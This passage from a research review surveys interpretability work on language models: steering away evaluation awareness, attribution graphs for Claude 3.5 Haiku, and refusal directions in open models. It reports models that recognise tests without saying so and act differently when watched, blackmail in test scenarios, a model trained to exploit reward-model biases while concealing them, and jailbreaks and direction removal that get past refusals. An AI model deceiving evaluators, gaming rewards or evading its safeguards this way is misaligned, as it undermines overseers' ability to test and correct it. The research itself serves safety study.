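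Later work makes a side effect harder to rule out. A team at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the approach on an open model, GLM-5, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. According to *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, the team also made control vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences. A vector from a pair that differed only in whether a woman put a book on the top or the bottom shelf changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one meant to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. The team still thought Anthropic had probably found a real effect. These controls are stricter than random features because they are made from sentence pairs, like the vectors being tested. Even a well-chosen control may point partly toward the target, and *SteerCheck* (2026) notes that earlier studies had not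 measured by how much.

More direct evidence comes from a model whose behavior outside evaluations is known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to Python code during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Steering the model with a vector taken from it before this training made its behavior during evaluations more like its behavior in ordinary use. The method can therefore uncover a hidden difference in behavior, though adding type hints is much simpler than a willingness to blackmail someone.

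The Sonnet case is better evidence that a vector from a single pair of prompts can be enough than that autoencoder features were useless. Google DeepMind's researchers also count the case against autoencoders because that vector worked best, but this is only partly fair. In longer, multi-turn tests, the feature for fake or suspicious content was one of the two vectors that most clearly increased several kinds of bad behavior.

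### When a method stops working

The most serious objection is that people who don't know why a method works may not notice when it stops working. Gao made a similar argument for full understanding. In the Sonnet experiments, one sign of success was that the model mentioned being tested less often, and this sign is becoming less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier UK AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked after an interaction, identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A steered model that doesn't mention a test may therefore still have recognized it.

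Donnelly and colleagues looked for signs of such silent awareness. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations using ten linear probes, the Jacobian lens and a model trained to answer questions about activations, but none was reliable. The result may not extend to the scenarios Anthropic used, since the model mostly reacted to obvious exam questions and almost never produced the symbol in blackmail-style scenarios. Still, researchers can't yet count on these tools to check whether steering has worked.

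Steering may also become harder as models improve. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models of several sizes say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. In smaller models, some steering strengths produced the wrong answer without doing too much damage, but the largest models became incoherent before they gave it. The author used a very simple method and suspects that a well-known fact is harder to override than a vague impression of being in a test. Steering methods can improve too, as commenters replied, but evaluators would then have to keep finding better ones. *Steering Awareness* also raises the worry that a model that notices the steering might become more suspicious that it is in a test.

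The pragmatists reply that no available method comes with a guarantee, and that testing methods on the most capable current models is one of the best ways to predict what will work on the next ones. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy task could differ from the real goal. One commenter suggested also giving current models abilities that future ones may have, such as recognizing a trick researchers use to extract secrets. Nanda agreed that this could answer narrow questions but prefers natural examples such as Sonnet 4.5, because artificial ones may have quirks of their own.

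This reply reduces the risk but does not remove it. A method can pass its tests on every current model and still fail on the first one capable enough to cause a disaster. In the discussion of the team's post, Rohin Shah, also of Google DeepMind, said that practical work of this general kind could prevent a catastrophe, though people might not know beforehand that they had succeeded. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, prefers work that would provide that knowledge if it succeeded. But full reverse-engineering would provide it only if someone completes the work, and until then its supporters also have to rely on methods they only partly understand.

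### Goals and timelines

Google DeepMind's researchers say they chose their approach because their priority is for AGI to go well and they want their work to pay off within about ten years. They particularly value results within two to five years, because they think AGI could arrive that soon and that those scenarios are the most important to influence. Someone confident that AGI is decades away would have less reason to hurry, but the researchers would still recommend objective tests, since they think long projects also progress faster with regular feedback. They would give the same advice to people who simply want to understand neural networks.

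They also expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models. If those systems are very different, success on today's proxy tasks will provide little evidence about them, though most experimental safety research would have the same limitation.

Ngo objects to choosing research by its expected benefit at all. He doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, and thinks a ten-year limit discourages discoveries of that kind. Shah answers that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but its members disagree about how many.

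## Do explanations of single outputs add up? Evidence from attribution graphs

If most progress comes from small steps, explanations of single outputs should eventually add up to an explanation of a behavior such as refusal. Attribution graphs are the most direct evidence on whether they do. Researchers have used them to study refusals by a commercial model and a hidden goal in an experimental one, and have documented many of the method's failures.

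### From a prompt to a graph

Anthropic published its method in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The first step is to train a transcoder, which takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output using a few active features. Because a transcoder imitates a step of the computation, rather than describing an activation as a sparse autoencoder does, researchers can trace how one feature affects another.

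The team uses cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Models often strengthen the same concept over several consecutive layers, and a single cross-layer feature can represent all of those steps. This makes the graphs shorter and easier to read, but it also hides steps that the model may actually use.

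The researchers trained transcoders for a small research model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku. In the largest Haiku transcoder, about 235 features were active on each token on average, and the normalized reconstruction error was about 22%.

A replacement model keeps the original model's attention heads but uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement would presumably be higher on easy text.

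A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time doesn't reliably show why the original gave a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study, with two corrections. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's. They also hold the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each position) and the activation-rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The local model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

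### The arithmetic of an edge

With these parts frozen, each feature has a linear effect on the inputs of later features. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge = a × w, where w = Σ (output vector of s at layer ℓ) · J · (input vector of t)

Here a is the activation of s, and the sum runs from the layer of s to the layer before t. J describes how a change in the residual stream at the position of s carries over to the position of t, through the residual connections and the frozen attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

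Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study Haiku. In their introductory example, Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to features that promote the word "Austin", and also a direct shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Here is a version with three features and invented numbers:

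| Edge | Source activation × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| Error term → Texas | | 1 |
| Texas → Austin | 3 × 2 | 6 |
| Dallas → Austin | 4 × 0.25 | 1 |

The Texas feature's activation is 2 + 1 = 3, and the Austin feature's is 6 + 1 = 7. The Dallas feature supplies 2/3 of the input to Texas and 1/7 of the input to Austin, while Texas supplies the other 6/7 of the input to Austin. Dallas's total influence on Austin, both directly and through Texas, is therefore 1/7 + (6/7 × 2/3), or about 71%. The remaining 29% comes from the error term, which nobody can interpret.

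Full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output, calculated as above, and prune the lowest-ranked ones. The default settings typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and reduce how much of the behavior the graph explains by 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

The same example shows why a graph holds only near its own prompt. Each unit of Dallas adds 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 = 1.25 to Austin, so removing all four units should leave Austin at 2. But suppose the Texas feature switches off when its input is below 1.5. Removing Dallas lowers that input to 1, so the feature switches off and Austin falls to 0.

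### Tests on the original model

A graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers check it by changing features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features in Haiku, the Texas features weakened, but the features that promote naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

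Part of this agreement is automatic, because as long as attention stays frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next one is almost bound to match the graph. Only the effects further along are a real test. Ameisen and colleagues also usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change an answer, so they had to push them to negative values. They think this is because their features only partly capture the mechanisms.

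In a broader check, the team removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. The graphs' predictions of which later features this would affect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The team also applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighboring steps than for long chains.

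### Refusal, a jailbreak and a hidden goal

Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. It usually begins refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues made a graph for the word "I". They then made graphs for 200 varied harmful requests and averaged each feature's influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused.

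The researchers distinguished two main kinds of feature. The first responds to specific dangers, such as backdoors in software, mostly in ordinary text. These features feed into the second kind, which responds to harmful requests of many types in conversations with an assistant. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned about the separate dangers during its initial training, and that fine-tuning then connected them to a general concept of a harmful request. As evidence, they note that transcoders trained without fine-tuning data had very few refusal features.

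This explains more than one output, because the same features recur across many prompts. However, Lindsey and colleagues didn't report whether those few dozen features alone would reproduce Haiku's refusals or predict which new requests it refuses. The graphs also explain only the first word, which is a reasonable proxy for the decision to refuse but not for the rest of the response.

The jailbreak case shows why the first word may not be enough. Haiku began to comply with a harmful request, then refused partway through its answer. The graphs suggest that features for harmful requests, which promoted a refusal, competed with mechanisms that favored finishing the current sentence grammatically and consistently. The refusal came at the start of a new sentence, and features that respond to new sentences seemed to help produce it. When the researchers switched these features off but kept attention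 patterns frozen, Haiku mostly still refused, in different words. When they let the attention patterns respond to the change, it kept complying. The important effect therefore ran through attention, which the graphs had left out.

For the third case, Lindsey and colleagues used a model that Marks and others had trained to have a hidden goal. Marks and others first trained it on fictional documents about the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also began to exploit biases that appeared only in the documents, and it learned not to mention them.

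Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all of 100 short conversations, whatever the subject. When they presented the same messages without the conversation format, it was active in only one. The model apparently represented the biases whenever it was acting as an assistant. Inhibiting this and related features had large effects in two examples:

- The model liked to follow a poem with a verse about the poem itself. The probability that it would do so fell from about 48% to about 12%.
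- After listing law schools, the model urged users to call the emergency services in 42% of 50 sampled answers and to vote in 56%. These rates fell to 6% and 0%.

In another example, the model recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup. Training had directly rewarded adding chocolate to recipes. Most of the influence on the answer came from pathways that didn't involve the bias features, but inhibiting those features still changed the answer to "vegetables".

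Of the three cases, this comes closest to explaining a behavior, because one group of features affects several habits that seem to have little in common. The chocolate example also shows that habits with a common origin can have partly separate mechanisms, which the poem graph alone would not have shown. Lindsey and colleagues knew about the goal before they started, unlike the auditors in blind tests of this model.

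### Which prompts the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases successes and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When they studied how Haiku plans rhymes, for example, they found features for the planned word in about half of the poems.

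The bias matters because whether a graph fails depends partly on the mechanism behind the output. Suppose a model refuses some requests through a chain of MLP features and others mainly through attention. Only the first kind of refusal will produce clear graphs. A researcher who collects only those graphs will see the same mechanism in each, and may conclude that refusal has a single mechanism.

The method can also fail on unusual requests. When a user disguised a request for malicious software by scrambling some of its words, Haiku refused. But almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. An account of refusal should cover such requests, since attackers use them deliberately.

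### The best case for adding up

In August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organizations published a review of work on circuits. By then, several groups had reproduced many of the original findings in small open models. The review describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

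Addition is also the task for which researchers have come closest to a general account. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

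The team then looked at all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept only the features that were active on at least ten of these sums and examined the connections between them. Most of the connections were easy to interpret, and together they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59, so in this case explanations of single outputs did add up.

Feature labels are unusually easy to check for addition, because researchers can plot a feature's activity on every possible input. The plots showed that some labels the team had based on samples of text were wrong. For example, the team had labeled one feature as detecting sums that end in 5, but it detected pairs of numbers ending in 6 and 9. The team expects its labels for the many kinds of refusal feature to be much less precise, and researchers can't check them the same way because no one can list every possible request.

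Even for addition, the combined account may not be the best one. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, but the graphs contain features that act like entries in a lookup table. According to the joint review, training a transcoder preserves information but can "shatter" the geometry of the original representation. So researchers could combine thousands of accurate graphs and get a long list of special cases instead of the simpler rule behind them.

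### Grouping features and connecting them

To combine graphs, researchers have to decide when two prompts use the same part of the model. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features in larger dictionaries were even more specific. Smaller dictionaries have more general features but capture less of the computation.

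The team deals with this by sorting related features by hand into groups called supernodes. The grouping depends on the prompt. In a graph of how the 18-layer model completes an acronym, three features for different uses of the word "digital" form one group, because only the initial D matters. In a text about digital cameras, their differences could matter. A researcher might also put different features into a "refusal" group on each prompt, and the matching names would make the graphs look more alike than they are.

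An alternative is to study global weights, the team's term for connections that don't depend on the prompt. The simplest kind measures how closely the output of one feature matches the input of another. Millions of features share the residual stream, so many pairs that are never active together have large weights by accident. This is called interference. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games.

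Ameisen and colleagues reduce the interference by multiplying each weight by the source feature's average activation, where moments count more if the target feature is strongly active. A weight of 5 between two features that are never active together becomes 0, and a weight of 1 becomes 3 if the source averages 3 when the target is active. After this adjustment, many more of the connections for the game feature made sense.

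However, the adjustment also removes some connections that matter. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so their adjusted weight is 0. Haiku depends on such a connection when it answers factual questions. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar people suppress them. Haiku therefore names Michael Jordan's sport but refuses to name one for an invented person. To explain why a model did not refuse, researchers may need to find inactive features, which an ordinary attribution graph omits.

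Long outputs are also hard to explain, since a refusal of 100 tokens could require 100 graphs. The joint review lists graphs for long texts as an open problem, along with merging graphs from different prompts.

### Adding attention

The gap in attention was the first that Anthropic tried to close. In the original graphs, if a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the explanation is that a head attended to option B. This leaves out how the model knew that B was right. In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs by breaking down the attention score itself. The score for attending from one position to another is approximately

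score = Σ (activation of feature i here) × (activation of feature j there) × (weight for the pair)

with additional terms for constants and errors. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the relevant heads were attending to features that mark a correct answer. When the team moved these features to a different option, Haiku chose that option.

Kamath and colleagues also found a mechanism that carried over to another task. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend more strongly if the color fits the object, and others if it doesn't. The same heads appeared to distinguish a correct sum from an incorrect one. Explaining a behavior requires finding mechanisms that recur in this way, although this comparison involved only a few prompts.

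The extension has drawbacks. It replaces the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, so effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may be even more specific to the prompt. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head didn't attend to other positions. In the multiple-choice example, error terms still hid part of how Haiku determined which answer was correct.

Other groups have tried to make attention itself easier to interpret. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention heads with simpler units and presents a full graph of how a two-layer model continues a repeated sequence. The group OpenMOSS has since combined such units with transcoders, and Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model internals, can produce the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*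 (2025) uses additional training to make GPT-2's attention sparser. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the attention effects then required 3.4 times fewer heads and 16 times fewer pairs of positions. All these models are small, so the results provide little evidence about attention in a leading model.

### Comparing many prompts

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested directly whether a model uses the same parts on different inputs. The researchers found a separate circuit for each input to a task, then calculated how much of it belonged to a consensus circuit, made of the parts that recur on at least half of the inputs. They used two methods for estimating which parts matter:

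| Parts of the circuit | Median reuse, first method | Median reuse, second method |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The high figures for whole MLPs explain little, because an MLP has so many functions that it will be involved in nearly everything. The low figures are a problem for anyone who hopes to combine detailed graphs. When the researchers required a neuron to recur on at least 85% of inputs, reuse was effectively zero.

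But even when overlap is low, a few shared neurons could produce most of the behavior while thousands of others vary with the wording. The circuits in this comparison contained the top 10% of neurons, and 3.9% of those is about 0.4% of all neurons. The circuit that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement, which worked across a whole set of sentences, has only on the order of 100 neurons, or less than 0.05% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

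*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found a similar pattern with features. Its graphs explain a probe's reading for a concept, such as toxicity, instead of the next token. Across 100 prompts, the graphs differed at the periphery, but the features that best predicted the probe's reading recurred more often than other features. This shared core was clearest for toxicity and sentiment, where a few features for specific words recurred often, and weaker for reasoning. Features tied to particular words may fail on a request that avoids those words, so a core shared across one set of prompts may not be the core of the behavior.

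Researchers also have to choose what counts as shared. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) studies single facts by phrasing each one in several ways, and discards features that respond in opposite directions to different phrasings. It then combines each remaining feature's scores in one of two ways. Suppose that one feature scores 4 on each of four phrasings, while another scores 16 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest:

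| Combined score | Scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 | Scores of 16, 0, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (square of the average square root) | 4 | 1 |
| Peak (square root of the average square) | 4 | 8 |

The first feature ranks higher than the second by breadth but lower by peak. Breadth seems the natural choice for a general account of refusal, but it would give a low rank to a feature that is active on only one kind of request, and a dangerous exception might depend on such a feature.

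### Automating the analysis

Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced researcher can usually understand the overall picture in a graph within one to two hours, if the method works on that prompt. At that rate, one person would need most of a year to analyze 1,000 prompts by hand, so several groups have tried to automate the work.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model groups and labels the features in a graph. The researchers made graphs for 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia and had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each graph was. They read the top ten and found two of them interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the text had mentioned water, and Gemma 2 2B, the model being studied, went on to name a river. The experiment suggests that AI can narrow the search for interesting graphs, but it doesn't show how often graphs are informative,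 since nobody read the other 990.

*ADAG* (2026) fully automates the description of attribution graphs. It also comes closer to a safety problem, because it found groups of components behind a case of harmful advice from Llama 3.1 8B, and steering these groups affected the behavior. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to additional prompts. As a control, the researchers also intervene on the same number of random features at each layer, chosen from outside the labeled groups.

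Automation also makes it easier to produce many plausible-sounding explanations. If an AI system gives the label "harmful request" to different features on 200 prompts, we can't tell from the labels alone whether it has found one mechanism or 200.

The underlying replacement models have improved only gradually. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets a transcoder distribute its active features unevenly across layers instead of fixing the number per layer. Over 100 prompts, this change raised the share of influence that passed only through interpretable nodes by 0.04. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially neurons, and Arora and colleagues used neurons alone to get results similar to those of one of Anthropic's case studies. If neurons work as well, researchers can avoid training a transcoder, but they still have to combine the graphs.

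### A test of whether graphs compose

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also requires more of a replacement model than accurate activations. The model should explain behavior on its own, and perturbing it should have the same effects as perturbing the original. A local replacement model can't meet the first requirement because it takes its error terms and attention patterns from the original model's run.

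For refusal, a convincing test could start with graphs for several hundred requests, including harmless ones that look harmful. Researchers would merge these graphs into one circuit, with fixed groups, connections and rules for attention. They would then test it, unchanged, on requests in other languages, in long conversations and in disguised forms. With only the merged circuit working normally, the model should refuse or answer each request as it did before, throughout its response. The circuit should also predict some unexpected failures, as the bracket circuit did, and outperform random features and a simple probe.

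The most informative comparison would be between the merged circuit and new graphs made separately for each test request. Suppose the new graphs predict the effects of interventions with a correlation of about 0.7, as in Anthropic's check on 20 prompts. If the merged circuit does nearly as well without being rebuilt for each request, the explanations of single outputs have added up to an explanation of refusal. If its correlation is close to zero, each graph may be accurate about its own prompt, but the model is doing something different on the next one. Investigators could still use graphs to explain individual incidents, but they would have to make a new graph for each.

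## Does a direction that controls refusal explain refusal?

No one has yet merged several hundred attribution graphs into a single tested circuit for refusal. Some researchers instead start with a direction that controls refusal, then look for the components that set its value and the components that use it to produce the response. Refusal is now the best-studied case of connecting a top-down finding to circuits.

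### One direction in 13 models

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified the direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference in average activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each formatting token between the instruction and the answer. They then kept the vector that worked best on a small validation set.

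To test whether the direction causes refusal, Arditi and colleagues removed it throughout each model, and the models refused far fewer of 100 new harmful instructions. When they added it at one layer, the models refused harmless instructions too. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most general benchmark scores, but accuracy on TruthfulQA fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA's questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies are close to the kind that models refuse.

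This is better evidence than most steering results, because removing the direction suppresses the behavior, one of the stricter tests Zou and colleagues had proposed. But Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say it is unclear what the direction represents. It could represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Their prompts can't separate these possibilities, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones.

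### Harmfulness and refusal

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared such cases with ordinary ones at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for accepted harmful requests were close to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, activations for the same requests were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. So the activations group by harmfulness at the first position and by whether the model will refuse at the second. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2.

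Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone can't distinguish them. The team therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Their examples were a cake and a bomb:

| Request | Normal answer | After steering with the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
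| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The results for the harmfulness direction are convincing, since the answer changes both ways. The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues infer from the unchanged answer about the cake that the model still classifies the request as harmless. But the direction also pushes the model toward "No" on the bomb, so the model's classification of the cake request could have changed without affecting its answer.

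A reader of the team's post about the work raised the related objection that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. One of the researchers, replying for the team, agreed that the direction may elicit refusal words fairly directly, and said it would be interesting to find out whether models represent the idea of declining at all. The name "refusal direction" therefore describes what the vector does when researchers change it.

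Separating harmfulness from refusal can help detect jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. On persuasive jailbreaks of Qwen2, a classifier based on the harmfulness signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. A monitor that checked only the refusal direction would presumably have missed many of these jailbreaks.

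If harmfulness and refusal are separate, something has to connect them. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tests for a connection by swapping the outputs of harm-detecting attention heads between paired harmful and neutral prompts, keeping everything else fixed. In five of six models, the heads that write the refusal direction responded as expected. Swapping one way accounted for 19.5 to 34.6% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, and swapping the other way accounted for 39.4 to 70.6%. So detection feeds into refusal, but these heads don't account for the whole gap.

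A model also represents much more about right and wrong than its refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, built a three-dimensional subspace of moral content in OLMo-3-7B from stories, fables and ethics questions, then swapped increasingly large parts of it between 42 pairs of matched requests. Larger swaps changed the model's moral judgments more, but the effect on refusal leveled off at what a single direction for harm could produce. About three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral subspace.

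The refusal direction in OLMo-3 also barely resembled its counterpart before fine-tuning (cosine similarity 0.155), whereas the moral subspace had formed during initial training. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning connected Haiku's existing representations of dangers to refusal. The details may not hold for other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal seemed to depend on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. Two models can therefore both have a refusal direction even if their refusals depend on different information.

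### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that only one direction controls refusal. They used optimization, rather than averaged activations, to find vectors that affect refusal in both halves of the causal test while changing little on harmless requests. Their vectors did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average, which suggests that part of the original damage came from how Arditi and colleagues extracted the direction.

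Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basis vectors with non-negative weights. If the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (1, 2) but not (1, −2). They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Directions from higher-dimensional cones worked less reliably, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

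Many directions could all act on the same later components, so finding many directions doesn't prove there are many mechanisms. Even directions at right angles can depend on each other. Suppose an activation is (3, 1) and a later layer adds the first number to the second, making the second 4. Setting the first number to zero beforehand leaves the second at 1. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of effect in real models, where removing one refusal direction weakened another at right angles to it in later layers.

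They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer studied. They found several directions that approximately met this standard and still affected refusal, though each new one had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together reduced refusal more than removing the original direction did. They concluded that several independent mechanisms produce refusal.

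### A direction the model doesn't use

It is also possible that some of these directions control refusal through a pathway that the model normally leaves idle. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen. Here is a version of their example with three units that feed into a refusal score:

| Unit | Value for a harmless request | Value for a harmful request | Weight in the score |
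|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The score is 0 for the harmless request and 4 for the harmful one. The difference comes entirely from C, because A has no effect on the score and B is never active. The harmful activation has a component of (2, 2, 0) along the direction halfway between A and B. Adding this component to the harmless request raises the score to 2 × 2 = 4. Removing it from the harmful request leaves (2, −2, 4), which lowers the score to −4 + 4 = 0. The direction passes both halves of the causal test, although the model never uses B.

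The average difference between the two requests is (4, 0, 4), which includes C. Averaging is therefore less likely to produce this illusion than optimizing a vector for its effect, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. They do offer some evidence against the illusion. They searched for text strings that would weaken one of their independent directions, and adding these strings to harmful prompts got past refusal 36% of the time. Input text can therefore affect the direction, but the model may not use it when processing ordinary requests.

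*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) proposes comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. In the example, copying both A and B from the harmful request gives (4, 0, 0) and a score of 0, which exposes the problem. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. Patching a misleading direction in one MLP lowered the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP raised it by 8%. A direction that they considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, so a mismatch is a reason for suspicion but not proof. Other researchers have replied that effects through idle pathways can still be meaningful.

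### Refusals of other kinds

Models refuse for many reasons besides safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are beyond the model's abilities or too vague to answer. The directions differed, but steering with them had similar effects. Based on sparse autoencoders, the researchers attribute this to a core of refusal features that all the categories share, with other features affecting the style of each refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise reports separate directions for refusing because of missing knowledge and because of danger. The choice of direction influenced the reason the model gave for refusing.

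A harder case is a model that refuses because its instructions tell it to refuse everything. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals in two small models. A single direction was enough to control safety refusals, and different extraction methods produced distinct directions that worked about equally well. For instructed refusals, even five directions together weren't enough. Removing them had little effect in Llama, and in Qwen it changed refusals but also made the text less coherent. Instructed refusals may have more to do with following instructions than with refusing, so a different mechanism would not be surprising. But a customer service bot that declines every question about competitors refuses for this kind of reason, and the safety direction alone would not explain it.

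Models that reason in writing are another exception. According to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), written reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal. Reblitz-Richardson reports that changing gpt-oss-20b's written reasoning can make the model more or less likely to refuse. An explanation of refusal in such a model would have to cover how the request leads to the reasoning and how the reasoning leads to the answer. Barez and colleagues also caution that researchers construct and interpret refusal directions differently across models and settings.

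### Tracing the effect of steering

Several teams have tried to connect the direction to the model's components. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, looked for the components that write it by removing the direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP blocks in four models. Removing it from only 28 to 48% of the blocks before the chosen layer reproduced 88 to 101% of the full effect. Attention contributed most of the signal that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, while some MLPs worked against the refusal direction. In Qwen3-4B, intervening only on the blocks outside the selected set still had a noticeable effect, which suggests that this model has backup components.

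Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied what happens after the direction. Their method finds the connections that carry the effect of steering through a whole response:

1. Generate an answer with steering and one without, and keep the cases where steering changes a refusal into an answer or the reverse.
2. Run the steered and unsteered models on the same text, so that they can be compared word by word.
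3. Ignore every position where both versions favor the same next token.
4. At the remaining positions, estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference, then average over positions and responses.

About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the steering effect in three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. This improves on graphs that explain only the first word of a refusal.

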